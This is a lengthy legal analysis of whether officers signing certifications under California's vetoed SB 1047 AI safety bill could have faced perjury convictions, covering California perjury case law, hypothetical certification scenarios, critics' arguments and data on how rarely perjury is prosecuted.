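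The July text still required two forecasts. The officer had to describe the harms that the model might reasonably cause or enable, and assess the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. These requirements are the closest the July text comes to supporting the Y Combinator letter, because a developer would have had to anticipate misuse in a document signed under penalty of perjury. But the officer did not have to promise that no other harms would occur. The forecasts also concerned a model that the company had already built, tested and put into use, whereas the March determination concerned one it had not begun to train.

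The categories overlap in practice. "We ran these tests and the model failed to design a pathogen" is a statement of fact, "the tests were adequate" is a judgement, and "nobody will get the model to design a pathogen next year" is a forecast. A careful lawyer would have drafted the certification to separate such statements and label the last two as opinions, which the bill neither required nor forbade.

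### Who would have signed

The chief technology officer or someone more senior, such as the chief executive, had to sign the annual certification, so an ordinary engineer or researcher would not have signed it. At a large company, the officer would have relied heavily on reports from others, which explains why the bill required a description of the officer's checks. At a young company, the chief technology officer is often a founder, so the warnings to founders had some basis for the few startups that could afford to train a covered model.

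The certification due within 30 days of release was looser about who had to sign. The bill required only that "a developer" submit it, as earlier versions had for the certification before training. Someone would have had to sign for the company, but the company could have chosen anyone from its chief executive to a compliance manager several levels down. Naming the same senior officers in both places would have closed this gap.

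The bill's definition of "developer" also changed. Until June, a developer was a person that "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model. "Person" included individuals, so an engineer who helped create a model could have thought the definition covered her. That reading would have been strained, since an employee cannot adopt a company's safety protocol or shut down its data centres. The definition expressly excluded end-users and application developers who used models made by others, a group that included most startups.

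The Assembly committee's amendments replaced this with the narrower definition described earlier, which covers only those who carry out very large training runs. *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers*, an August 2024 guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, quotes the bill's list of what counts as a person, which ends with any other "nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert".

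An individual could still have been a developer, but only by personally training a model on that scale, so the developer would nearly always have been a company. Government bodies appear to fall outside the list, which partly answers Jernite's point that public institutions also train large models. The list would have covered a loose coalition of researchers, which he also mentioned, as a group acting in concert. Such a group might have no chief technology officer, and the bill did not say who should sign for it.

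## What has to be proved to convict someone of perjury in California?

To convict someone of perjury over a signed document, a California prosecutor must prove that the signer knowingly made a false statement about something important. The California Penal Code's *Section 118* (2024) applies to people who lie under oath or in a document that state law allows them to certify "under penalty of perjury". SB 1047 did not define perjury, so this general law would have governed its certifications. The law applies wherever the person signs, so it would have covered an officer who signed at a head office in Texas.

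### The elements of the crime

Judges explain perjury to juries with a standard instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025). For a written certification, the prosecution must prove six things:

1. The defendant certified something under penalty of perjury, in circumstances where the law permitted it.
2. The defendant wilfully stated that the information was true, knowing it was false.
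3. The information was material, which means roughly that it mattered.
4. The defendant knew that the statement was under penalty of perjury.
5. The defendant intended to certify falsely.
6. The defendant signed the document and delivered it to someone else, intending it to circulate as true.

A false application for a driver's licence can meet all six. In *People v. Flores* (Johnson, 1995), a state appeal court upheld a perjury conviction for one. Alfred Flores held two licences in slightly different names. In February 1991 the Department of Motor Vehicles revoked one of them after three convictions for driving under the influence, and he signed a form confirming that an employee had told him so in person. In July he applied for a duplicate of the other licence. He ticked boxes stating that he had never had a licence suspended or revoked and had not applied under another name in the past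 seven years, then signed below a warning about perjury. The form he signed in February made it very hard for him to claim that he didn't know about the revocation.

Flores had left out the date and place of signing, and argued that this made the application worthless as evidence. He also pointed out that legislators had since changed the law to require a signature under penalty of perjury only on original applications. Johnson rejected both arguments, holding that anyone who signs a form under penalty of perjury must fill it in truthfully, even if the law did not require such a signature.

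SB 1047 would have required its certifications outright, so the first element would have been easy to prove. California had also punished false reports to a regulator as perjury before. In a much older case, the California Supreme Court said that perjury under the state's building and loan law essentially consisted of verifying a false report under oath and filing it with the commissioner.

Under section 124, part of the perjury chapter in the California Penal Code's *Section 118-131* (2009), perjury is not complete until the signer delivers the false certification to another person, intending it to pass as true. Giving it to a colleague to file might therefore be enough. An officer who later tried to correct a false certification could argue to the jury that this shows she never meant to lie, but the correction would not be an automatic defence.

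### Materiality

A false statement about something trivial is not perjury, and the jury decides what is trivial. *People v. Kobrin* (Arabian, 1995) established this for California in a case about a restraining order. Nathan Kobrin had given a court an affidavit under penalty of perjury. In it, he claimed that a neighbour had threatened or intimidated him in eight incidents. Police watching his flat became suspicious, and he admitted writing the threatening notes himself.

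At his perjury trial, Kobrin argued that parts of the affidavit were true and that he would have obtained the order on those parts alone. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider this and instructed jurors that the statements were material. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction because a defendant has a constitutional right to have a jury decide every element of a crime.

The test in *Kobrin* was whether the false statement "might have been used to affect" the proceeding. Those words come from section 123 of the California Penal Code. The rest of the section rules out two defences: that the defendant did not know the statement was material, and that it had no effect on the proceeding.

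An SB 1047 certification would not have been part of a court proceeding, so a judge would probably have looked instead to Kennard's (1990) opinion in *People v. Hedgecock*. A jury had convicted Roger Hedgecock, a former mayor of San Diego, on twelve counts of perjury over financial disclosure forms that state law required him to file. Prosecutors said he had hidden financial support from wealthy backers. The Attorney General argued that anything the law required on the forms was automatically material. Kennard rejected this argument, pointing out that such a rule would not help a court decide whether an error like misspelling a contributor's name was material.

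Kennard held that a misstatement or omission on these forms was material if there was a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would consider it important in judging whether the candidate deserved office or whether the official could act without financial bias. She also concluded that legislators had meant to reserve perjury for the more serious violations of the disclosure law, since they had provided milder penalties for minor ones. The court reversed Hedgecock's perjury convictions because the trial judge had not let the jury decide materiality.

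SB 1047 also had civil penalties for lesser failures, so the same reasoning would have fit it. A court might have asked whether a reasonable person would consider the false statement important in judging the developer's compliance or the danger of its model. Under that standard, a false claim to have tested whether the model could help someone make biological weapons would easily have been material, while the wrong job title for an outside consultant would not.

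### Knowledge, wilfulness and section 125

Jurors must acquit a defendant who "actually believed that the statement was true", even if the belief was mistaken. This rule is a standard part of the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction on perjury.

Section 125 seems at first to remove much of this protection. It treats an unqualified statement of something a person "does not know to be true" like a statement the person knows to be false. Nobody can know for certain that an AI model is safe, so read literally, the section would make almost any unqualified certificate of a model's safety a crime. Opponents of SB 1047 could have made a better argument from this section than from anything in the bill itself.

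The California Supreme Court rejected the literal reading in 1898. Carl Von Tiedeman had been on trial over a forged deed. He said in his defence that a woman posing as the landowner, Harriet Christy, had deceived him. A lawyer showed him a photograph and asked whether this was the same Mrs Christy he had met. He answered "Certainly", and prosecutors charged him with perjury, alleging that the photograph showed somebody else. The trial judge told the jury that if the photograph was not of the woman he had met, he was guilty, because a person cannot know something that is untrue.

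In *People v. Von Tiedeman*, Garoutte wrote for the Supreme Court, which reversed the conviction because the judge's instruction would have let the jury convict an honest man. He gave the example of a witness who swears that John Smith was somewhere on Saturday night but actually saw him there on Sunday. He explained that section 125 is meant for witnesses who testify about a matter they know nothing about. They must speak "with the consciousness" of not knowing, and intend others to accept the statement as fact. He also quoted older authorities to show that carelessness is not enough, even if a little diligence would have revealed the truth.

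On this reading, section 125 would have exposed an officer to a perjury conviction if she swore that her company had run its safety tests when she knew she had no idea whether it had, but not if she had read the test reports and believed them.

Garoutte added that a witness who knowingly testifies from ignorance is guilty even if the testimony happens to be true. He did not need that remark to decide the case, and it is hard to reconcile with *People v. Hagen* (1998), where Werdegar wrote that perjury under section 118 requires proof that the statement was false.

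*Hagen* is more important for its account of wilfulness. The Penal Code's general definition of "willfully" requires only a willingness to do the act, not an intent to break the law, and the Attorney General argued that this was enough for perjury. Werdegar disagreed. Relying on *Von Tiedeman*, she wrote that the speaker must also be aware that the statement is false, or be aware of not knowing it to be true.

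*Hagen* concerned a highway patrol officer who had omitted from his tax returns money that his wife had embezzled. Lying on a California tax return is a separate felony, closely related to perjury, and the court held that the taxpayer must intentionally violate a legal duty he knows about. A taxpayer who misunderstands tax law in good faith therefore has a defence. Wiener's comparison between the bill's certifications and a tax return is slightly inexact, because *Hagen* did not extend the tax rule to section 118. A company officer who misread SB 1047 would have had to rely on her belief that what she signed was true.

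At least one court has treated recklessness less carefully. In *People v. Bass*, Fourt (1959) wrote that a defendant who "spoke rashly and recklessly" about something he did not know to be true might well have committed perjury. Ralph Bass had sworn that a doctor gave him some narcotics, but the doctor testified that he had not met Bass until long afterwards. Fourt also found that Bass was determined to deceive the court, so the remark about recklessness did not affect the result. *Bass* is an intermediate appeal court decision, and the state Supreme Court endorsed *Von Tiedeman* again almost forty years later. A prosecutor could still cite *Bass*, but it is weak support for convicting someone who believed what she signed.

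The standard jury instruction could cause some confusion on this point. If the evidence supports it and a party asks, the judge can add a sentence based on section 125. Jurors then hear that stating something without qualification when the speaker "does not know whether the information is true" is the same as knowingly stating a falsehood. The sentence omits Garoutte's condition that the speaker be conscious of not knowing. Jurors would also hear the sentence on honest belief, but a defence lawyer in an SB 1047 case would have had good reason to ask for clearer wording.

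### Opinions and literally true statements

Stating an opinion can be perjury, but only if the speaker does not hold that opinion. In *People v. Dixon* (1950), the court applied this rule to Jack Dixon, an ambulance driver who had been in a collision. Dixon testified at two civil trials that he "would estimate" his speed at between 20 and 30 miles per hour, but later swore in an affidavit that he had been driving at more than 50. Appealing his perjury conviction, he argued that evidence of his actual speed did not directly prove his estimate false.

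Dooling replied that under such a rule, anyone could lie safely by adding "in my opinion". The prosecution had to contradict the facts behind the opinion and produce evidence that Dixon did not hold it. His own affidavit and his admissions to the police proved that he did not. A driver who honestly misjudged his speed would have committed no crime.

Many statements in an SB 1047 certification would have been opinions of this kind, such as a judgement that a model's safeguards were reasonable. An expert's testimony that they were unreasonable would not have been enough to convict. The prosecutor would also have needed evidence of what the officer thought when she signed, such as a message to a colleague calling the safeguards useless.

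A literally true statement is even less likely to lead to a conviction, though it may mislead. In *Cabe v. Superior Court* (Boren, 1998), a man faced a perjury charge over his answer to a judge who was questioning prospective jurors. The court held that a literally true but incomplete answer to a compound question could not support the charge, according to *the whole truth*, an article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. The article contrasts Cabe with another prospective juror, Meza, who intentionally kept his hand down in response to a judge's question. An appeal court upheld Meza's conviction because, in the circumstances, keeping his hand down amounted to a false "no".

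Written forms leave less room for technically true answers. Hedgecock faced charges for omissions as well as for what he entered, and Kennard's test of materiality covers both. An officer who knew of a serious danger and left it out of SB 1047's annual certification could not safely have relied on the rest of the document being accurate. This partly supports Ramaswamy's warning, in his letter for a16z, about officers who omit a possible harm, although an officer who had never thought of the danger would not have been hiding it.

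### Proof that the statement was false

California does not allow a perjury conviction if the only proof that the statement was false is the testimony of one person other than the defendant. Suppose an engineer testified that her company had never run the tests its chief technology officer had certified. Her testimony alone would not be enough to prove the certification false, but it could be enough if server records also showed that no tests were run. Jurors can also rely on the defendant's own testimony if it shows that the statement was false.

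The supporting evidence can be indirect, so the modern rule is easier for prosecutors to meet than the one in *Dixon*, which required direct evidence of falsity from at least one witness. AI companies keep extensive electronic records, so proving that a test never took place might not have been especially hard. Proving what an officer believed about a model's risks would have been much harder because, as Dooling noted, no witness can testify directly to another person's state of mind.

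If prosecutors charge several false statements in one count, jurors must all agree on at least one particular statement that was false. A jury could not convict someone over a long certification if six jurors found only the account of the tests false and the other six found only the account of cybersecurity false.

### The sentence and who may prosecute

The California Penal Code's *Section 126* (2024) sets the sentence for perjury at two, three or four years. Until October 2011, people convicted of perjury served that time in state prison. Legislators then changed the law so that they normally serve it in county jail, as people convicted of many less serious felonies do. People with certain serious or violent felonies on their record still go to state prison. A first offender convicted over an SB 1047 certification would therefore normally have gone to county jail, not to prison as Chamber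 of Progress said.

A judge can also grant probation. *Perjury*, a guide by a criminal defence firm, lists probation with up to a year in jail among the possible outcomes. Kobrin and Hedgecock each received three years' probation with a year in county jail before the Supreme Court reversed their perjury convictions. Flores, who had lied to get his licence back, received three years in state prison under the old rules.

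The person who signed would usually have been the one at risk. But a chief executive who deliberately got a subordinate to sign a certification they both knew was false could have faced the same punishment, because California also makes it a crime to get someone else to commit perjury.

County district attorneys bring most criminal charges in California, including those against Kobrin. The Attorney General can also prosecute and usually represents the state on appeal. The Frontier Model Division might have been the first to notice a false certification, but it could only have referred the matter to a prosecutor.

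A district attorney with jurisdiction could have prosecuted a false certification without waiting for the Attorney General. This also weakens Ari Kagan's prediction of light enforcement, which was based on the Attorney General's lack of capacity.

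## Could an honest mistake about a model's safety have led to a conviction?

An honest mistake would probably not have led to a conviction. A prosecutor would have had to prove that the signer knew the certification was false, or at least knew she had no idea whether it was true. But SB 1047 would have required officers to swear to judgements as well as facts, and California's courts had developed their perjury rules in cases about photographs, driving speeds and disclosure forms, not the dangers of AI models.

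Four hypothetical cases show how the law would probably have worked. In each, the chief technology officer of an AI company signs the annual certification in the bill's 3 July text, which LegiScan reproduces, knowing that she does so under penalty of perjury, and sends it to the Frontier Model Division. A prosecutor could therefore easily prove the formal elements of the crime. The verdict would depend on whether the certification contained an important false statement, whether she knew it was false, and whether she meant to certify falsely.

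| Case | Important false statement? | Knowledge and intent? | Perjury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest assessment, then unforeseen misuse | Doubtful | No | No |
| Signature without any checks | Yes, if the company had not complied | Only if she was aware of not knowing | Possibly |
| Concealed test results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experts divided over "reasonable assurance" | Open to dispute | No, if she sincerely agreed with one side | Probably not |

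### An honest assessment followed by unforeseen misuse

Suppose the company tests whether its model can help with biological weapons or known kinds of cyberattack, and the results fall within the limits in its protocol. The officer reads the reports, describes both dangers in the certification and swears that the company has complied with the bill. Eight months later, criminals use the model to attack a power grid by a method nobody had thought to test, causing $600 million of damage.

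Her factual statements are still true, because the company did run the tests and get those results. A court might conclude from the attack that the safeguards were not reasonable and that the company therefore had not complied. That would be an important error in a document meant to certify compliance. But she believed what she signed, so under the standard jury instruction jurors would have to acquit her. The company could still face a civil suit.

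Y Combinator's letter described this situation, and the law on it is fairly clear. The remaining doubt comes from section 125, the rule on unqualified statements, because the officer could not have been certain that her company's safeguards were reasonable. But the California Supreme Court has read the section to protect people who have grounds for what they say, and she had read the test reports. A prosecutor could argue that by stating compliance without qualification, she claimed more knowledge than anyone could have about so new a technology. To accept that argument, a court would have to depart from more than a century of precedent.

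### An officer who signs without checking

Suppose instead that the company never ran the tests in its protocol, and the officer signed without reading anything. The certification is then false on an important point, and whether she committed perjury depends on what she believed. If the head of safety had told her that the tests were complete and she believed him, she was at worst careless, which is not enough for perjury. If she swore to compliance while aware that she did not know whether anyone had run the tests, Section 125 covers her statement even on the Supreme Court's narrow reading.

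The July certification would have made it hard for her to stay vague, because she had to describe her checks. If she invented a review, she would be lying about her own conduct, which is much easier to prove than a lie about a model's risks. If she wrote truthfully that she had relied on the head of safety's word, the Division would learn that her signature gave little assurance, but she would be far less likely to face a perjury charge. The shorter certification due after release would not have put her at this risk.

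The law is less settled for an officer who suspects bad news and avoids opening the report. She is conscious of not knowing, so the Supreme Court's test seems to cover her, but her lawyer would argue that she was merely busy. It is also unclear whether an officer who checked nothing and turned out to be right would be guilty, because *Von Tiedeman* and *Hagen* support opposite answers, though if she claimed to have made checks, that claim would still be false.

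### An officer who conceals dangerous test results

Now suppose the tests show that the model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent. The officer reads the results, tells her staff to keep them out of the certification, and swears that the company's assessment found no serious danger. A prosecutor could prove every element of perjury, because the certification had to give the outcome of that assessment and she knowingly gave a false one. The prosecutor could prove from the test logs that her statement was false, and from her instructions to staff that she knew it.

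Under the law, an officer could go to jail for lying even if nobody misused the model, because perjury is complete once the officer signs and delivers the false document. Y Combinator had suggested instead that a developer could go to jail over misuse without having lied.

She might claim she thought the results were a fluke. If the jurors believed her, that could be a defence to a charge of lying about the model's risks, but not to a charge of lying about what the tests had found. She could have protected herself by reporting the results and explaining why she distrusted them.

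Listing the other tests accurately but leaving out the nerve agent would probably not have protected her from conviction. The bill required her to report the outcome of the assessment, and she swore that the company had complied with the section containing that requirement. A court would probably find that the omission made her statement of compliance false.

The July text also barred developers from making false or materially misleading statements about their safety and security protocols in a way that broke other state laws. If the officer lied about the protocol, the company could have faced a civil suit as well as the officer facing a criminal charge.

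### An officer whose experts disagree

Suppose five specialists review the company's protocol, and three think it is good enough. The other two write a memo arguing that the tests for biological weapons are too weak, because they do not show what a determined user could get out of the model after fine-tuning it. The officer reads the memo, sides with the majority and certifies compliance, swearing among other things that the protocol provides "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

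This would be hard to prove false, because the bill didn't specify how much confidence was enough. Even if a jury decided that the protocol fell short, the officer would have a good defence as long as she really agreed with the majority.

The memo would still be the most dangerous document for her defense because it would prove that she knew about the objection. A prosecutor would search her messages for any sign that she privately agreed with it. An email in which she wrote that the dissenters were right but the launch could not wait would be strong evidence that she had lied.

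A court would also have to decide two points with little guidance from the bill. First, it might treat "reasonable assurance" as a legal standard that the company either met or missed, rather than as the officer's opinion. That would make it easier to prove the certification false, though the prosecutor would still have to show that she knew it was false. Second, the court might hold that she should have mentioned the memo, because the annual certification required an assessment of the risk that the protocol would not be enough. The bill did not expressly require her to report minority views, but she would have been much safer describing the disagreement and explaining her choice.

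### The same mistakes under the March text

As the bill stood in March, the sworn document was the positive safety determination, in which a developer said before training that it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability in its model. Suppose a company expects its next model to be weaker than one already on the market, explains why, and signs the determination. The model turns out to be stronger, and a year after release someone uses it in a cyberattack.

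The attack would not by itself prove the determination false. A company can reasonably rule out something that later happens, just as a doctor can reasonably rule out a disease that the patient turns out to have. The attack would prove even less about what the signer knew, since the model did not exist when she signed.

But section 125 would have been a greater danger to her in March than in July. An officer signing the July certification could point to tests of a finished model. In March there was nothing to test, so a prosecutor could say she knew that she did not know what the model would do. She could answer that she had sworn to what she could reasonably exclude, and on what basis, not to how the model would behave. That would be a good answer if the court read the document as a judgement rather than a promise. The bill's clause on good-faith errors would not have helped her, because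 a year after release was far too late to use it.

Even supporters of the bill disliked this arrangement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which proposed abolishing the exemption in June, called it confusing that developers had to assess a model "before it exists". Its analysis quoted CalChamber's complaint that a developer could not judge a model without training it and could not train it without judging it, a "perpetual catch-22". The complaint fairly described what the exemption required of developers who claimed it, but CalChamber was wrong to conclude that the bill prevented companies from training frontier models altogether. A developer that did not claim the exemption could still train its model under the bill's safety duties.

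The officer whose experts disagreed would also have been in a weaker position in March, because to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability is a stronger claim than to have reasonable assurance. If two of her five specialists thought that the planned model might help someone make a biological weapon, a jury could well doubt that she believed she had excluded it. But the determination was optional, so a careful lawyer would have told her not to sign and to accept the safety duties instead. By July, an officer whose company had released a covered model had to swear to a statement, though it was a less risky one.

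### Swearing to contested science

Andrew Ng, the AI researcher, argued in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that honest developers could not tell whether they were complying. He pointed to the requirements to describe the critical harms a model might cause and to protect models in ways "appropriate" to the risks, including from highly skilled and well-funded attackers. Leading researchers disagreed about both, he wrote, so he asked how a team of developers was supposed to swear to them. He added that a senior lawyer in California's government had studied the bill carefully and found it hard to understand.

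Ng was right about the science, but the certification did not require an officer to settle it. The officer had to describe the harms that a model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the protocol would fail, and could truthfully write that researchers disagreed about both. Ng himself also suggested that a developer that relied on expert advice could cite that advice to show that it had not intended to lie. The July certification would have recorded such reliance, because it had to include contact details for any third parties the company used to validate compliance. His complaint about the cost of hiring these experts is harder to answer, especially when applied to young companies.

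Critics had a similar objection to "reasonable assurance". Brookings, which rejected many of the attacks on the bill, accepted that the phrase was less well established than "reasonable care", which has hundreds of years of precedent. This uncertainty would have hurt developers in a civil suit, because they could not know in advance how much a jury would demand, but it would mostly have helped the defence in a perjury trial. It is hard to prove that an officer knew her statement was false if she believed it was true under a sensible reading of the phrase.

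Ng also described a developer that releases a model with safeguards it believes are reasonable. A few years later, when opinions about AI have changed, "some aggressive prosecutor" convinces a jury that the safeguards were not reasonable in hindsight. This scenario fits a civil trial better than a perjury trial. If a jury found the safeguards unreasonable, the company could have faced a large penalty. To convict the officer of perjury, the jury would have had to find that she did not believe her statement when she signed it. Later changes in expert opinion would not show what she believed then, although they might make jurors less inclined to believe her.

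### Unqualified statements

Section 125 remains the critics' best legal argument because its wording doesn't protect a founder's honest belief, and that protection comes only from case law.

An officer could have reduced her risk under section 125 by qualifying her statement, for example by certifying that the company had complied "to the best of my knowledge, after the checks described below". The July text did not forbid such wording, but it let the Division set the format of the annual certification, and the Division might have required an unqualified statement. Legislators could have removed this doubt by writing the qualification into the bill.

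### Ambitious prosecutors and the cost of an investigation

Brookings reported a warning that "an ambitious prosecutor" could use the perjury provision as a weapon. This was plausible because, after a disaster involving an AI model, the voters who elect California's district attorneys would want someone to blame, and the certification would have named a senior executive who had sworn that the company had followed the rules.

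The prosecutor would still have needed evidence of what that executive believed. In California, a grand jury or a judge at a preliminary hearing must find enough evidence before a felony case can go to trial. That requirement would have stopped a case based only on the harm the model had caused. But the standard is much lower than the one for conviction, and a memo from dissenting experts might have met it.

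An investigation can also be very damaging even if it does not end in a conviction. Police might seize the officer's laptop and messages, she would need her own lawyer, and her employer might suspend her for months or years. Roger Hedgecock and Nathan Kobrin both had their perjury convictions reversed, but only after a trial and an appeal to the state's highest court.

Most of this would probably have happened without a perjury provision. After an attack that killed many people or caused $500 million of damage, the authorities would have investigated the company whatever its officers had signed, and the Attorney General could have sought the same records in a civil suit. The perjury provision would have added a personal risk for the officer who signed, whether honest or dishonest. Ng predicted that some developers would respond by not releasing their most advanced products. Nobody can say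 how many would have done so, but the personal risk would have been a real drawback of the provision.

### Dean Ball and the jury instructions

Dean Ball argued that the definition of perjury would not protect honest developers. After the Senate vote of 21 May, he agreed in Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047* that perjury means lying to the government, but asked what would count as a lie when a developer certified that a model was "impossible to misuse". That phrase overstated the test, which still depended on what the developer could reasonably exclude.

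Ball argued that the Frontier Model Division would decide this, because the bill let it write jury instructions for developers charged with perjury. He listed five factors that the Division had to consider, including how rigorous a developer's safety protocol was, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how carefully the developer had investigated the risks. If Ball was right, a jury might have convicted an officer because her company's precautions were worse than a competitor's.

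But these instructions were meant for civil suits. In the March text, they were for "actions brought by individuals injured by a hazardous capability", according to the California Legislature's analysis for the Senate Judiciary Committee. The July text called for instructions in "actions involving violations" of the section on developers' safety duties, which the Attorney General would enforce by civil action. Neither version mentioned perjury in connection with the instructions.

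Ball was discussing the version of 16 May, which came between the two. He quoted the list of factors but not the paragraph before it, which required the instructions. The factors suggest that the instructions were meant for injury suits. One was whether following the protocol "might plausibly have avoided causing a particular harm". Jurors need to consider that when someone has been hurt and blames the developer, but it would not help them decide whether an officer had believed a statement she signed before training began.

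He also exaggerated the Division's power. It could only propose jury instructions to the Judicial Council, which writes California's standard ones and already had one for perjury. The July text let the Council decide whether to adopt them. If a judge had told jurors to convict an officer because her company's protocol was poor, an appeal court would have had the same reason to reverse as the Supreme Court had in *Von Tiedeman*, the case about the photograph.

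Similar factors appeared when legislators amended the bill in August. According to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the quality of a developer's protocol and its investigation of risks became relevant to whether it had taken "reasonable care", a standard from civil injury law. The earlier lists seem to have been meant for the same use.

A narrower version of Ball's argument is sound. In a perjury trial over the July certification, the prosecutor would first have needed to show that the company had not complied with the bill. A judge might have applied the civil standards to that question, and jurors might then have compared the company's protocol with its competitors'. The factors could therefore have helped prove that the certification was false, but not that the officer knew it was false.

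### "Increased incarceration costs"

Ball also cited the Senate Appropriations Committee, which estimates what bills would cost. He reported that its analysis listed "increased incarceration costs" as one of the bill's leading expenses. He concluded that the committee doubted Wiener's account of a limited and unambiguous bill, and that California was preparing for the costs of "criminalizing AI development".

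Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener*, a page that tracks the bill, lists two analyses by the committee, dated 3 and 16 May, and records the committee's 5–0 vote for the bill. A committee that estimates costs has reason to mention jail costs even if it expects few convictions, or none of honest people, so the estimate is not an opinion about whether the law is clear.

The line about "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury" was already in the digest of the 16 April text, California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), which came before the version that Ball discussed. The bill expanded the crime by adding new documents in which a lie would be perjury, but it did not change what a prosecutor had to prove.

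Other states estimate these costs in much the same way. The Alabama Legislature's *Fiscal Note Senate Bill 1* (2024), on a bill reviewed by its elections committee, listed possible extra costs for local jails and the prison system, depending on how many people were convicted of the new offences. A fiscal note from the Missouri Senate (2026) includes comments from the state's corrections department because the bill would extend the penalties for perjury to false affidavits. These notes show that officials count such costs for bills that have nothing to do with AI, and Ball offered no evidence that California's committee meant anything more by the words he quoted. Two notes from other states cannot show how often the committee uses those words.

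### The judgement of Brookings

On 27 September 2024, two days before the veto, Brookings listed the perjury claims among the four most significant misrepresentations of SB 1047. It concluded that perjury would probably not have worked in court the way Y Combinator suggested. That conclusion is right for unforeseen misuse and probably right for an officer whose experts disagree. Brookings did not discuss section 125, which matters most for an officer who signs without checking.

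It also wrongly described companies' safety and security protocols as submitted under penalty of perjury. In the July text, the perjury wording applied to the certifications, not to the copy of the protocol that a developer sent to the Division. The difference is slight in practice, since the officer had to swear that the company had a protocol that met the bill's requirements.

Brookings considered whether a criminal penalty was wise separately from whether the claims about it were accurate. It wrote that, given the scale of the harms the bill addressed, intentionally lying about a protocol "might warrant criminal liability", even if prosecutors seldom enforced it. Civil penalties might not have deterred the officer who hides the nerve agent results, because they would have fallen on her company, which might have accepted a fine to release its model on time. A prosecutor could have charged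 her personally with perjury, even before anyone used the model to make the weapon.

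## How often is perjury prosecuted in California?

Perjury prosecutions appear to be rare in California compared with how often people lie under oath, but there seems to be no published statewide count. Brookings also cited this rarity in response to the claim that developers would go to jail. It wrote that perjury is "rarely charged and even more rarely convicted" because intent is hard to prove, and that the threat of it serves mostly to stress the need for truthful testimony. Brookings gave no figures, and its argument fits courtroom testimony better than written forms such as SB 1047's certification. Many of the perjury cases that California prosecutors bring concern false statements on such forms.

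### The missing statewide count

Police in California made 274,566 felony arrests in 2025, according to the California Department of Justice's annual statistical report, *Crime in California 2025* (2026). The Department sorts these arrests into categories such as homicide, theft and forgery, and lists the sections of law in each. None of the named categories includes section 118, the perjury law, so arrests under it apparently fall under "All Other Felony Offenses", for which the Department lists no sections. The only section of the perjury chapter in a named category is section 128, on perjury that leads to the execution of an innocent person, which the Department counts as homicide.

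Even if the Department reported perjury separately, its figures would miss some cases. When police arrest someone for several offences on the same day, the Department counts only the one with the heaviest possible punishment, so someone arrested for both murder and perjury appears only under homicide. It counts convictions similarly. Prison admissions would be an even worse measure, because people convicted of perjury since late 2011 have normally served their time in county jail.

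The Department groups arrests by individual statute codes, so it could probably count perjury arrests if someone asked. Without that count, nobody can say what share of felony cases involve perjury, or test Brookings's claim that convictions are rarer still. Convictions made up 61.2% of the outcomes the Department recorded for adult felony arrests in 2025, but there is no matching figure for perjury.

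A reference article from EBSCO, a company that runs research databases, puts perjury at "less than 1 percent of prosecutions". That figure is not specific to California. One percent of California's felony arrests in 2025 would be more than 2,700 people, so "less than 1 percent" could mean a few dozen cases a year or a couple of thousand.

The rest of the evidence is the opinion of people who work in or study the courts. Fox News' *Lying under oath draws California prosecutor's ire* reported that legal observers consider lying under oath "rampant" across the country, "yet rarely prosecuted". Samuel Gross, a University of Michigan law professor who edits a national registry of exonerations, said in KSL's *Lying under oath draws California prosecutor's ire* that witnesses on opposite sides typically tell incompatible stories and one side wins, "but no one is prosecuted for perjury". His registry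 had found perjury or false accusations in more than half of the nearly 1,900 wrongful convictions it had tracked since 1989.

These observers agree that perjury is rarely prosecuted, and they are probably right. But they are comparing prosecutions with the enormous number of lies, so there could still be many prosecutions.

### Lake County's perjury unit

In June 2016, Don Anderson, the district attorney of rural Lake County, north of San Francisco, set up a unit to investigate and prosecute perjury. It consisted of one of his 14 deputies and a full-time investigator. According to the ABA Journal's *California DA launches special unit to address plague of perjury*, the unit appeared to be the first of its kind in the country.

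Anderson acted because of the case of Luther Jones, who had received a 27-year sentence in 1998 for molesting his former girlfriend's daughter. The daughter was 12 when she testified. In 2016 she told Anderson that the accusation was false and that her mother, who was fighting Jones for custody of another child, had persuaded her to make it. Anderson and a defence lawyer went to court to free Jones, who left prison that February. Anderson also complained to The Press Democrat that lying in court was "just so very common", above all in family cases (*Lake County District Attorney Don Anderson launches program to prosecute liars*).

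The unit could not prosecute the case that had inspired it. It investigated the mother for getting her daughter to commit perjury, but Anderson said the three-year time limit for bringing that charge had passed.

By late November the unit had received about 40 referrals, mostly from lawyers, and had brought cases against three other people. The first was a woman on probation who had allegedly given the county's probation department fake reports. She faced four felony counts, including perjury and preparing false documentary evidence, according to Lake County News' *District Attorney’s Office reports on first sentencing for perjury unit*. In October she pleaded guilty to one count of perjury. The other two were a mother and her boyfriend, who had allegedly lied in a custody case by denying domestic violence and drinking.

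In March 2017 the unit arrested a woman for allegedly inventing an assault and accused her of two counts of perjury and one of filing a false affidavit, according to Lake County News' *District Attorney’s Office Perjury Investigation Unit arrests woman who falsely claimed assault* (2017). The unit was still active in May 2018, when Lake County News' *Hidden Valley Lake man arrested for perjury* (2018) reported the arrest of a man in another custody dispute on one count of perjury and one of perjury by affidavit.

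This small experiment shows that perjury is rarely charged partly because prosecutors choose to spend their time on other crimes. A prosecutor who chose differently had a guilty plea within about four months. But even a unit that worked only on perjury had charged just three people from about 40 referrals by that November. Some of the remaining complaints may have led to charges later, and some were no doubt weak, but the figures suggest that most accusations of perjury do not quickly become criminal cases.

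### Why cases are hard to prove

The lawyers who spoke to the ABA Journal about the unit gave several reasons for this, mainly that prosecutors must show the lie was intentional. Barry Pollack, then president of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, pointed out that honest witnesses forget things and see the same event differently. Angela Carter, the lawyer who helped free Jones, added that lawyers' questions confuse witnesses.

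Vague terms also make perjury harder to prosecute. The mother in the Lake County custody case later said she had not understood the legal definition of "domestic violence" when she denied it. Bennett Gershman, a law professor at Pace University, said prosecutors have to analyse the exact language of the question and the answer, and testimony about a term that vague may not support a conviction.

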